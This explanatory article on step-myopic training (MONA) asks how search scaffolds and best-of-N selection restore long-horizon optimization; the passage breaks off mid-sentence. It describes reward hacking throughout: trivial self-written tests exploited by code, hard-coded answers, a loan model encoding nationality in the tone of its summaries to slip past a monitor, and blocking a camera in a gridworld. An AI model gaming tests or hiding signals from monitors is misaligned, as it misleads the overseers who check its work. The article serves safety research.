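# Step-myopic policies inside search and agent scaffolds: who does the long-horizon planning, and what safety arguments must cover

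## Policies, steps and the programs that call them

Step-myopic training scores each of an AI model's actions separately and gives no credit for anything that happens later. Safety researchers study it because it gives a model no incentive to set up later rewards, for example by cheating in two stages. But models usually run inside a larger program, which can call the same model hundreds of times, compare the results and build on the best of them. Together, the program and the model can reach goals many steps away, even though training never rewarded the model for reaching them. It is an open question how much protection step-myopic training still gives in that situation, and what a safety argument must then examine.

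For example, a coding model could be trained on a reviewer's scores of individual edits, each judged by whether it seemed a useful next step, and never on whether the finished software worked. A company then puts this model into a short script. The script gives the model a bug report, lets it edit files until it outputs a message that it has finished, and runs the project's test suite. The script repeats this 300 times, starting from scratch each time, and keeps an attempt that passes the tests.

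The surviving attempt may contain thirty edits that make sense only together. For example, an early change to a data format might become useful twenty edits later. Most programmers who read the attempt would call it a plan. But it is unclear which part of the system did the planning, because training didn't reward the model for an edit's later benefits, the script contains no knowledge of programming, and the test suite returns only a pass or a fail.

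### Policy, step and trajectory

A large language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a training program adjusts a model according to the scores its actions earn, call such a rule a policy and write it π(a | s), the probability of action *a* in situation *s*. Here, "policy" refers only to the trained model.

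A step is the unit that training scores, and the designer chooses its size. It can be a token, a line of reasoning, a whole message or a tool call, which is a request that the surrounding program run something such as a search or a shell command. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) splits each step of a software task into a reasoning message, which leaves the files unchanged, and a tool execution, which changes them. *EngiWorld* (2026), a test of models on professional engineering software, defines a turn as one call to the model. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes one form of step-myopic training, ends a step wherever the policy receives a reward or a response from the environment that its next action could depend on.

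The size of a step matters a good deal, because a step-myopic policy can still plan within a step. If a step is a whole message of a thousand tokens, all of those tokens share one score, so training can teach the model to choose the early ones to set up the later ones.

A trajectory is the full record of a task from start to finish. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual notation:

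$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$$

Here $o_0$ is the task prompt, each $a_t$ is a model output, and each later $o_t$ is what the environment returns, such as an error message or the contents of a file. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports an average of 28 steps on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, and 33 on TerminalBench, where models work at a command line. Some trajectories in the paper's collection reach 200 steps.

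### Reward, return and the discount factor

The reward $r_t$ is the score for step *t*. The return is what a policy collects from that step onward, with later rewards counted at a reduced rate:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, a reward fifty steps away counts as much as one now, while at γ = 0 every term after the first vanishes and $G_t = r_t$. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward actions with a high expected return, so a policy trained at γ = 0 learns to maximize only the reward of its next step, which is what step-myopic means in the strict sense.

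Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that writes tests for a piece of software and then writes the software, which has to pass those tests. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a reviewer gives thorough tests 0.8 and suspiciously easy ones 0.5. The code then gets 0.4 against the thorough tests, because they are hard to pass, and 1.0 against the easy ones. The return on the test-writing step is as follows.

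| Discount factor | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| γ = 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Training favors the easy tests when the discount factor is above one half and the thorough ones when it is below. A discount factor below one half has this effect even if the reviewer doesn't know that easy tests would have helped the model later.

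Many training set-ups give no reward until the end. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the whole trajectory earns a single reward $R(\tau)$, which arrives with the last token. At γ = 1, every step has the return $R(\tau)$, so the first edit gets full credit for the final pass. At γ = 0.9, the first of 33 steps gets about 3% of it. At γ = 0, every step except the last has a return of zero and gets no training signal. A step-myopic policy therefore needs a score at each step from another source. In the proposals that matter here, that score is approval, meaning an overseer's judgment of how useful the step looks, made without checking what it later caused.

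### One run, part by part

Writers use "agent" in two ways. In *SWE-AGI* (2026), a coding benchmark, the agent is the model together with its front-end, its tools and the rules for using them. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reserves the word for the model plus the method that turns its outputs into actions, and calls the software around these the harness, or scaffold. "The agent is myopic" can therefore be true in one sense and false in the other. Using "policy" for the trained model and "composed system" for everything in deployment avoids this confusion.

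A run of the bug-fixing script starts with the goal text, which consists of the bug report and instructions such as "make the tests pass". The policy stores nothing between calls, so the script has to keep the goal text and send it again with every call.

The policy returns probabilities, and a small piece of code called the sampler draws from them. The sampler's settings determine how much the 300 attempts differ. If it always took the most probable token, the attempts would be nearly identical, and the test suite would be no help in choosing among them.

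When the model's output contains a tool call, the script executes it and appends the result to the memory that goes into the next call to the model. This memory often doesn't cover the whole task. In *EngiWorld*, the agents keep only the most recent 15 turns, while tasks that span several programs allow 150 turns at a command line or 300 in a graphical interface. By turn 100, a plan that the model wrote on turn 1 is available only if it survives in a file, in the goal text or in the state of the work. Other systems add an external store that the program searches for relevant notes. Chen and colleagues found nearly three times as many papers on such stores as on managing the text given to the model.

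A scorer ranks steps or whole trajectories. In the bug-fixing script, the scorer is the test suite, but it could also be a person, a second model, or a reward model, which developers train to predict human ratings. The search procedure determines what to do with the ranking. The script uses the simplest kind, which keeps one finished attempt and discards the rest, while other procedures branch from half-finished work. One set of weights can fill several of these roles. In Tree of Thoughts, an early search method that Chen and colleagues take as the reference point for its family, the language model that writes partial solutions also evaluates them.

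The last component is the stopping rule, which may be a limit on turns, a message from the model that it is done, or a result. *SWE-AGI* uses a result. The model sees 10% of the tests, writes software to a specification, and resubmits it until an evaluator reports that the hidden tests pass. *SWE-AGI* sets no explicit budget. This kind of rule makes the length of the run depend on an outcome score, which measures how the whole attempt turned out, regardless of what the policy's training rewarded.

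Larger scaffolds also retry failed calls and hand parts of the job to additional copies of a model. According to Chen and colleagues, the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. They also say the field can't yet measure how much of this ability comes from the model and how much from the harness, so no existing measurement can settle which one did the planning.

### Training and inference

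All of this happens at inference, when people use a finished model. During training, which comes first, a program runs the policy, scores the results, and changes the weights (the billions of numbers inside the model) to make high-scoring actions more probable. The weights don't change at inference, so when the script discards 299 attempts, it changes which outputs reach the user but not the policy's probabilities. The discount factor, γ, is part of the training calculation, so a deployed model has no γ that an operator could check or lower.

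A composed system can still improve with its weights frozen. Chen and colleagues describe Reflexion, in which a model writes feedback on a failed attempt and reads it before the next one, and Voyager, which built a library of working skills while playing Minecraft. In both, the program stores what the system learned as text or code, so inspecting the weights would not reveal it.

The boundary can also blur in the other direction, when results from the scaffold are used for training. SEAM, another system in the survey, keeps its main model frozen but continues to train a small add-on after deployment, using logs of successful runs. The company with the bug-fixing script would be doing something similar if it saved the attempts that passed the tests and trained the coding model on them. Training would then make early edits more probable because the attempts containing them later passed, so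 the policy would no longer be step-myopic, even if the original training code still set γ to zero.

### How developers train current models

The leading models of 2025 and 2026 are mostly not step-myopic, because developers train them largely on outcomes, and increasingly on the outcomes of long trajectories. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says reinforcement learning for reasoning is central to systems such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, partly because a program can check many of the answers automatically. *TRACE* (2026) explains that the reward in this kind of training is usually based on the outcome and arrives only after the whole run is complete. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) calls the method a standard part of training pipelines and notes that DeepSeek-R1 learned to backtrack and re-examine its own work without step-level supervision.

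Models that use tools over many turns show a similar but more recent trend. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has become a major way to train them, and many of the methods reward the trajectory as a whole. Rohin Shah heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and is the senior author of the MONA paper. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on 4 December 2025, he said that training over long multi-step trajectories had "only really started this year", and to varying amounts at different companies. He was speaking for himself, but with an insider's view that most of the literature lacks. Frontier developers publish few details of their training, and Chen and colleagues warn that their own survey under-represents unpublished industrial work. The shift toward outcome-based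 training is well supported, but its exact share in any one commercial model is not public.

According to the survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), older training on human preferences mainly shaped single replies. If a step is one message, that training is fairly close to step-myopic, and developers have added outcome training on top of it without necessarily dropping it. Some newer methods also score intermediate steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes methods that use auxiliary models or fixed rules to judge these steps alongside the final result. But scoring every step does not make the training myopic. Several of these methods compute the step scores from the final outcome, for instance by dividing the last reward among the steps that led to it, so an early step still earns credit for its later effects. The post that accompanies the *MONA* paper,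 also titled *MONA*, says that approval must not contain step rewards worked out backward from results.

Cost helps to explain why developers rely on outcomes. Chen and colleagues cite a well-known experiment on mathematics problems in which supervising each reasoning step clearly beat supervising only the final answer, but required 800,000 human labels. They think no agent project could pay for that on every task. Shah is more hopeful, and guesses that step-by-step approval would make current models more capable because they would learn which of their actions were good, though it would require much more human input. He said his paper had not tested this.

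A strictly step-myopic policy is therefore, for now, mainly a safety proposal and a test case. Farquhar and colleagues tried theirs on two-step tasks with a small Gemini model and in toy grid worlds. In January 2025 they advised against training current systems this way because the risks it addresses were still limited. By December Shah thought it "quite plausible" that developers should use the method, to the extent that cheating across several steps becomes a big problem. The policy is useful as a test case because its training gives no credit for later rewards, so the foresight in a composed system has to come from the text the model first learned from, the judgment of the overseer who approved its steps, or the program that calls it.

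## What it means to train a policy one step at a time

"Myopic" can describe a model's training objective, its internal reasoning, or its disregard for the effects of its own outputs. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), a forum post on language-model training, separates these meanings because only some of them would rule out the behavior that worries safety researchers. A step-myopic policy has a myopic training objective by definition, but its reasoning may or may not be myopic.

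### Next-token prediction as a test case

Language models first learn by predicting the next token of existing text. Each prediction gets its own score, so this looks like the purest form of step-myopic training.

A model scored only on the next token still has to reason beyond that token to predict it well. For example, it can better predict the next move in the record of a chess game if it works out how the opponent could reply several moves later.

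The objective is also less short-sighted than it looks. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the computations for later tokens can use intermediate results computed at earlier ones. When the model makes an error on the fiftieth token, training adjusts every computation that contributed to the error, including those at the tenth token. A model with limited capacity will therefore give up a little accuracy on the tenth token if it gains more on the fiftieth. The post cites ROME, an interpretability study, as evidence. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it immediately begins to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is".

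The post also describes informal experiments at the company Conjecture that blocked this channel. The team trained four ordinary transformers and four in which later errors could not adjust earlier computations. The models had 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The change reduced accuracy only slightly in the smallest model and more in larger models. The post gives no figures and warns readers not to treat this as strong evidence.

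A model trained on next-token prediction doesn't take the consequences of its outputs into account, because the text exists before training starts and no prediction can change it. A comment on the post illustrates this with a toy case. The numbers used here are invented and don't come from the comment. Half of the training texts begin with 0 and half with 1. After a 0, the second symbol is always 0. After a 1, it is one of eight equally likely symbols. A model that predicts these frequencies correctly has an average error of 1 bit on the first symbol and 1.5 bits on the second. If it raises its predicted probability of 0 for the first symbol to 90%, the first error grows to 1.74 bits and the second stays at 1.5, since half of the texts still begin with 1. But if the model wrote the first symbol itself and then predicted the second, the same change would cut the second error to 0.3 bits, and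 training would encourage the change.

This blindness is only partial when the training text includes language model outputs. Reinforcement learning removes it entirely, because the policy's own actions create the situations in which it earns later rewards. Step-myopic training restores some of it, because a step's score can depend on an overseer's prediction of later events but not on the events themselves.

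### MONA's objective

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with David Lindner, one of its developers, describes the idea as optimizing each action against a person's sense of whether it is a good one. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximizes the current reward plus the expected rewards of all later steps:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\right] \right)$$

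MONA replaces the sum over later steps with a single number from an overseer:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right)$$

Here $r^I$ is the instantaneous reward for the step itself, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval.

Consider the change to a data format that becomes useful twenty edits later. Suppose it breaks a test and gets an instantaneous reward of −0.1, while a quick patch gets 0.2. A policy trained on these rewards alone would learn to write the patch. But if the reviewer sees what the new format is for and gives it an approval of 0.6, against 0.1 for the patch, the totals are 0.5 for the format change and 0.3 for the patch. The policy then learns to change the format because the reviewer foresaw its usefulness.

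Developers can get approval from written rules, human ratings, a reward model or another AI system. The overseer only has to provide approval during training, so getting it can be slow and expensive. Farquhar and colleagues mention prediction markets and entire research projects as possible sources. They would also let the policy explain its action before the overseer scores it, although this makes it easier for the policy to win approval for a bad step. In one of their experiments, reward hacking returned when approval depended on simulated outcomes.

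The paper includes two proofs about how capable such a policy can be, both assuming perfect optimization. If approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for the whole task. If approval equals the future reward that an expert would expect, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert.

These results also show that if the reward has a loophole, approval that perfectly predicts future reward will teach a MONA policy to exploit that loophole. The protection therefore depends on overseers approving steps because they understand why the steps are good, not because they can forecast the reward.

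### Which variables the policy has a reason to control

The paper's main theorem uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from a decision to the things it affects and on to the rewards. A decision has a control incentive on a variable if directly controlling that variable could raise the rewards that count toward the decision. Everitt and colleagues had earlier shown that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to one of those rewards.

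In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next situation and, through it, every later one. The rewards from all these situations count, so the policy has a control incentive on every later situation and reward. Under MONA, an early step still affects what happens later, but only its own instantaneous reward and approval count. The control incentives therefore cover only the action's immediate result and these two rewards.

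In the test-writing example, MONA removes the reason to write easy tests, but the policy still gains from writing tests that only look good to the overseer, because the overseer's approval is part of its reward.

The theorem also doesn't prove that a shorter horizon always prevents more reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which a policy that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, so even the total reward doesn't always rise with the horizon. A short-sighted policy could also set up a hack because the set-up happens to score well by itself, and then complete the hack within its horizon. They think this is unlikely in the real world and much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, but it means they can't prove that MONA rules out any class of hacks.

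### How far ahead, and how large a step

Developers can also choose a setting between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning, which the paper calls M-step myopia. If M = 1 stands for MONA itself, the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{j-i}\, r^I(s_j, a_j) + r^A(s_{i+M-1}, a_{i+M-1})\right]$$

The policy gets credit for the rewards of M steps, and approval covers the rest. An ordinary discount factor instead reduces later rewards gradually. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away still counts for 35% of its value, while at M = 3 it counts for nothing. For M above 1, however, the cutoff is incomplete, because rewards beyond the horizon still influence how the policy learns to act on later steps, and this changes what the earlier steps earn. Farquhar and colleagues say the effect is hard to predict, though probably milder than that of optimizing the whole trajectory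 directly.

Making each step longer has much the same effect as raising M. A turn of dialogue or a single web request is a natural unit, but the authors advise developers to shrink the step to the largest size that overseers can evaluate accurately. The step should also be well below the size at which it could do unacceptable harm. For a weak model, these limits may still allow long steps. For a model far more capable than its overseers, nobody knows how short the steps would have to be.

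In the MONA paper's coding task, the policy can cheat within a single step by writing a program that checks for the test inputs and returns stored answers. MONA does not discourage this cheat because it needs no preparation on an earlier step.

### Writing tests, then code

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. In the two language-model tasks, the difference was whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first.

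The coding task used 1,149 short Python problems, 500 of them only for evaluation. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, wrote ten tests and then a program. A frozen copy of the same model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the fraction of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for long code.

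After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned the input unchanged. Later, its programs returned a constant. The MONA-trained model solved the sorting problem with Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more of the measured reward, but its programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both models tried the trick during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

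The overseer's scores did not favor thorough tests, since an easy test could also get full marks. The MONA model probably learned to write varied tests before this training, and MONA helped by not training that habit away.

The researchers also told Gemini that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, because it was already so good at these problems that training had little to improve. They believe this prompt affected learning in subtle ways.

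### Hidden signals in loan applications

In the loan task, the model summarized an invented application, then saw only that summary when deciding whether to accept or reject it. A monitor, again a frozen Gemini model, penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time (accept Welsh applicants, reject English ones), while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

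The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored higher, although the monitor penalized almost nothing in either model's summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not.

The ordinary model had encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. One Welsh applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, which the summary described as a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an English applicant with identical figures, the summary included a warning about an extremely low margin that needed careful consideration.

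A mistake in one experiment suggests that the monitor didn't drive the model to hide the information. The researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone. The researchers think Gemini already tended not to mention nationality, and that this shaped what it learned. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden signals between steps, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes them.

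To check whether the two steps coordinated, the researchers also had a frozen copy of the original model make the decision from the summaries. Early in ordinary training, the copy did almost as well as the trained model, so the summaries worked mostly because of how the original model already reacted to tone. Later, the trained model did much better than the copy, so it had learned to read its own signals.

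### The camera gridworld

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, allows longer plans. An agent moves around a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole, and earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, minus 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The intended behavior is to push one box in. The hack is to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in.

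For approval, Farquhar and colleagues computed a policy that behaved as intended and used its expected future reward. With a horizon of M = 1, the agent learned the intended behavior. As M grew, it increasingly learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even when the noise was high, it performed well without hacking at some horizon. With no approval, it also needed a longer horizon, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval. Longer horizons became safe when blocking the camera required more boxes.

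In a variant with a neural network, training started from a policy that always hacked, and MONA replaced the hack with the intended behavior. A method that only kept a policy from discovering the hack would have failed here.

The grid favors MONA because approval came from a policy that could already do the task properly, a reference that real overseers don't have. The researchers also built an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to teach two bidding agents to collude. The agents explored collusion but never settled on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent, and they reported the game only in an appendix.

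Farquhar and colleagues published the paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Heath, an independent researcher, later checked the gridworld in an unreviewed preprint, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), and reported the following rates.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
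| MONA, best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and ideal approval come from data that MONA's developers released. They confirm the developers' findings, but Heath did not repeat the neural-network training. Heath added the learned overseer by training two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behavior and one to predict hacking, and using the difference between their outputs as approval.

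The resulting policy did neither in about 88% of cases. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result leaves open whether a learned overseer can teach a policy to do the task without teaching it to cheat.

### Approval against reward

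Years before MONA, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah disagreed about whether this kind of training would help at all. In a 2020 criticism that Farquhar and colleagues cite, Ngo argued that step-by-step approval makes training much harder and that nobody had shown a clear safety benefit.

Part of his case was mathematical. Write A(s, a) for the approval of action *a* in situation *s*, and s′ for the situation that follows. For any approval function, there is a reward function under which ordinary reinforcement learning would favor the same actions:

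$$R(s, a, s') = A(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} A(s', a')$$

Suppose a step has an approval of 0.5 and the best next step has an approval of 0.4. At γ = 0.9, the equivalent reward for the first step is 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.14. The expected return from taking that step and then continuing as well as possible is 0.14 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.5, which equals the step's approval.

Conversely, if approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would expect, a myopically trained policy benefits as much from long-term planning as an ordinary one. *Non-myopia stories* (2023), a post on how short-sighted training might produce far-sighted behavior, includes this point under implicitly non-myopic objectives.

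Shah didn't dispute the equivalence, but argued that people make different mistakes with the two kinds of feedback. A small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic outcome the best-scoring one, while a small error in approval probably won't. In a well-known case he mentioned, a game-playing agent steered a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person scoring each action would not have approved of the circling.

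Ngo answered that a person could penalize the same behavior through rewards if they had an equal chance to notice it. He also doubted that approval could be useful and still avoid the problems of reward. He argued that a supervisor who approves of actions because they will help an agent collect berries will also approve of acquiring resources and power when they help with that. Shah replied that the supervisor would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries.

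Another of Ngo's examples is a policy that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. The supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, including the propaganda, to judge whether the opening paragraph will lead to a bestseller. An accurate prediction could influence the supervisor in the same way as the finished book, and a vague one would not be good enough to train a competitive novelist.

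Both agreed that they mainly differed over whether overseers can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they could, provided the overseer is more capable than the policy. He hoped to make overseers capable enough with AI assistance, for example by having a second model argue against the first. He accepted that an overseer less capable than the policy would probably have to rely on consequences, and that myopic training might then be little or no better than ordinary training.

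Later work moved closer to Ngo's view on two points. Shah had suggested that an overseer could watch a whole trajectory before approving its steps. Ngo objected that if the policy has manipulated the overseer by the end, the overseer will approve every step that led there. MONA, with Shah as senior author, forbids using a trajectory's outcome to decide whether to approve its steps.

The MONA paper also acknowledges some loss of capability. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, won one game with a move that experts first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because the overseer would not have seen its value.

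The experiments support Shah's position on tasks where a crude overseer is good enough. Ngo's objection is about tasks where the overseer must predict long plans in detail, which none of the experiments test.

Ngo and Shah agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. An overseer who approves chess moves for their long-term promise rewards a policy that can judge that promise, and the easiest way to judge it may be to plan many moves ahead.

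### What the guarantee covers

MONA guarantees that rewards for later steps don't reinforce earlier steps during training, but this doesn't determine how the finished policy will behave. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers succeed in giving a model a character, that character may lead it to hack in ways its rewards never encouraged.

*Non-myopia stories* describes how a model might give up immediate reward because it expects other versions of itself to do the same for it. Training would discourage this behavior whenever it lowered the immediate reward, but that correction would stop once training ended.

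The theorem also doesn't cover how the policy's outputs are used. Its diagram includes the policy's action and the rewards for it, but not a test suite that compares 300 finished attempts. When the bug-fixing script keeps an attempt that passes, it selects a whole sequence of edits using an outcome score, even though the policy's training never used one.

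## Choosing the best of many samples

The script that keeps one passing attempt out of 300 uses best-of-N sampling. The program draws N samples from the policy, has a scorer rate each one, and returns the one with the highest score. A sample can be a single step or a whole trajectory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as using a reward model to rerank outputs rather than using it as a training objective. The weights stay the same, but a user who sees only the returned samples is in effect dealing with a different policy.

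### The distribution after selection

The new policy's probabilities follow from the old ones. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than output *y*, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of N draws then scores no higher than *y* with probability F(y)^N, and strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^N. If no two outputs share a score, the difference is the probability that the program returns *y*, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove:

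$$\pi_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

Suppose the policy writes its highest-scoring program 1% of the time. Then F = 1 and F⁻ = 0.99, so best-of-100 returns that program with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Researchers usually measure how far selection moves a policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the outputs the program returns, of the logarithm of π_N(y)/π(y), and it is zero if selection changes nothing. To calculate it, replace each output's score with its quantile *u*, the share of the policy's draws that score lower. If draws never tie, *u* is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw, and the winner's quantile has density $N u^{N-1}$. The divergence is therefore

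$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This gives 1.84 for N = 16, 3.62 for N = 100 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in samples adds at most about 2.3, so by this measure best-of-N moves the policy slowly as N grows.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound for a language model, because a model with finitely many outputs can produce the same one twice. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, however large N becomes. The formula is nearly exact when N² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1, which is plausible for long trajectories. Tied scores also lower the divergence. If attempts are scored only as pass or fail, 1% of them pass, and the program chooses at random among those that pass, best-of-100 has a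 divergence of 2.27 instead of the formula's 3.62.

### At most N times more likely

A simpler bound applies to every scorer, including one that an attacker designed. Let *p* be the probability that a single draw has some property, such as containing a security hole. The program can return a sample with that property only if at least one of the N draws has it. For independent draws, this gives

$$P(\text{returned sample has the property}) \le 1 - (1-p)^N \le Np$$

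Selection can therefore multiply the probability of any event by at most N. The looser limit, Np, holds even if the draws aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The limits for an event that occurs once in a thousand draws are as follows.

| N | Divergence, at most | Probability after selection, at most | Simple bound Np |
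|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | 100% |

The factor N applies to one choice among N draws. If a program chooses among N candidates at every step, each choice can contribute another factor of N. With ten candidates at each of ten steps, the upper limit on a particular sequence's probability is 10^10 times its original probability. That limit rules out almost nothing, and the effect of selection depends on what the scorer favors.

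### Selecting steps and selecting trajectories

At each step, a program can generate several candidates and keep the one with the highest approval. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) works at this level, checking a coding agent's intermediate decisions about what to inspect, run, edit and submit. The program can also let the policy finish N attempts and then compare the finished attempts. *SWE-World* (2026) does this on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, using a model that predicts a test report for each attempt. Success rose from 55.0% with one attempt to 68.2% with the best of eight. Two other rankers reached only about 59.5% with eight attempts, so the gain depended heavily on the quality of the scorer.

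The two kinds of selection can have very different effects on the same step-myopic policy. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a step-trained coder writes trivial tests with probability 0.05 and, when it has done so, writes code that exploits them with probability 0.2. Both happen in 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of trajectories. If trajectories with both get the highest outcome score, best-of-N returns one whenever it occurs among the N attempts.

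| Attempts | Program returns the trivial tests with the exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Selection also makes the first step more common in the attempts the program returns. Trivial tests appear in 5% of the policy's attempts but in about 65% of the attempts that best-of-100 returns, assuming the scorer treats attempts with trivial tests but no exploit like any others. The tests themselves are not scored, so the increase comes from what the code does with them one step later. Setting γ to zero removed this credit for later results from training, but the selection program brings it back at inference.

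These figures assume that the exploit scores higher than every honest attempt. A pass/fail scorer gives both the same score, so the program chooses at random among the attempts that pass. If 30% of attempts pass honestly and 1% pass by cheating, it returns a cheat only about 3% of the time. But on a harder task where 0.1% pass honestly and 1% still pass by cheating, best-of-300 returns a cheat in about 88% of runs. Outcome selection is therefore most likely to return a cheat on tasks that the policy can rarely solve honestly.

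Now suppose the program selects the tests by approval before the policy writes any code, and approval doesn't depend on how much of the problem the tests cover. Each of the 100 candidates still has a 5% chance of being trivial, and selection by approval leaves the winner with the same 5% chance. The exploit rate stays at 1% if the program samples the code once. If it samples the code many times and keeps a version that passes, the exploit becomes almost certain whenever the tests are trivial, but its overall rate can't exceed 5%.

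Real approval may not be this neutral. If the overseer favors thorough tests, selection almost eliminates trivial ones, since the program returns them only when every candidate is trivial. If the overseer always ranks trivial tests highest, best-of-100 returns them 99.4% of the time. A milder bias can arise by accident, because the overseer in MONA's test-writing experiment ignored coverage and simple tests are easier to get right. If trivial tests always earned full marks and other tests did so half the time, choosing among the full-mark candidates would raise the trivial share from 5% to about 9.5%. Step selection therefore protects against a two-step hack only to the extent that approval doesn't favor the hack's first step.

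### Over-optimizing the scorer

In the trivial-tests example, more samples raise the measured score and make the software worse. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking, and they first measured it carefully with reward models trained on human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments. They then selected outputs with a small model and measured their quality with the large one. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

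$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the scorer. Quality rises until d = α/2β and then falls. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4, or about 150 samples, and the gain there is 1.0. At about 22,000 samples the gain has fallen to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples and then confirmed its prediction for 60,000.

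Their models belong to the GPT-3 generation, but two of the findings still bear on how to assess a composed system. A larger policy reached its peak quality at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one, which suggests that the point where quality began to fall depended more on the scorer than on the policy. Reinforcement learning also used far more divergence than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimization. A divergence of 3.6 from sampling therefore isn't equivalent to 3.6 from training, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare the two.

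Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They state that, as N grows, true quality under best-of-N either moves steadily in one direction or turns exactly once. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a more limited result. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at score quantile *u*. The expected quality of the returned sample is

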